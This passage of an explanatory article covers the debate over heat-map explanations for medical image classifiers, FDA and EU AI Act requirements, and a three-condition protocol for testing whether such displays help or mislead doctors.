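Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanations are unlikely to create justified trust or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. A doctor sees a highlighted area and has to guess why it affected the model's output. If the area contains something medically relevant, the doctor will tend to assume that the model used it as a doctor would.

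Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that misuse is a reason to train users, not to abandon the method. They point out that many researchers misunderstand p-values, yet nobody concludes that science should give up significance testing. They also argue that explanations let developers discard implausible models before an expensive clinical trial, and that doctors who question individual predictions can alert developers to wider faults.

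However, Cinà and colleagues largely concede the point for images. If a health record system highlights a patient's glucose level, the doctor knows what that number means, but a highlighted kidney on a scan has no such clear meaning. Their case for explaining individual predictions is therefore strongest for data other than scans.

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi thinks developers should use explanations to audit systems for flaws and bias, while doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because it was trained on a different population. The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. They still disagree, mostly about whether better explanations and training could make a single map useful to a doctor.

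Jabbour's age model illustrates the difference between the two uses. A doctor sees one map with the bones highlighted while treating a sick patient. An auditor can look at a thousand maps, notice that most of them highlight the bones, and then test whether the score rises with age among patients who don't have pneumonia. The auditor can also withdraw the model, which protects every patient.

A simple rule for doctors, such as "ignore the prediction if the heat misses the lesion", would not work well. With the Grad-CAM maps from the colonoscopy study, doctors following this rule would have ignored about half of the classifier's confident, correct predictions. They would also have missed any shortcut inside the lesion.

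### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses disease from medical images as a medical device. The University of Michigan reports that the FDA, in its guidance, asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Such guidance is not binding. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice, but not software that analyses medical images. Adding a heat map to an image classifier therefore doesn't remove the need for FDA review.

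Approval doesn't generally require a heat map. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* notes that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved used black-box models, and warns against requiring explanations produced after the fact.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an outside body. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions automation bias, and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness. None of these articles prescribes heat maps. The original text applies the rules to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so that date may have changed.

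### Testing the display before using it

A heat map can change doctors' decisions for better or worse, so a developer who wants to show one should test it as part of the product.

1. **Use three conditions.** Compare doctors working without AI, with predictions alone, and with predictions plus heat maps. Without the middle condition, the maps get credit for the predictions.
2. **Include wrong predictions.** Some should come from a model that relies on a known shortcut, with the maps that this model really produces.
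3. **Vary the advice at random.** Different doctors should see right and wrong advice for the same case, so that difficult cases don't distort the comparison.
4. **Report right and wrong advice separately.** An average depends on how many wrong predictions the researchers happened to include.

The separate figures also show what could happen if the classifier gets worse at a new hospital. Take the physicians who saw boxes on chest X-rays, and suppose that they respond to advice in the same way everywhere. If the advice is right 95% of the time, their expected accuracy is

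0.95 × 92.8% + 0.05 × 23.6% ≈ 89%.

If a shortcut fails at the new hospital and the classifier's advice is right only 75% of the time, the doctors' accuracy falls to about 76%. Because the doctors would correct few of the extra errors, the hospital needs to monitor the classifier's own accuracy.
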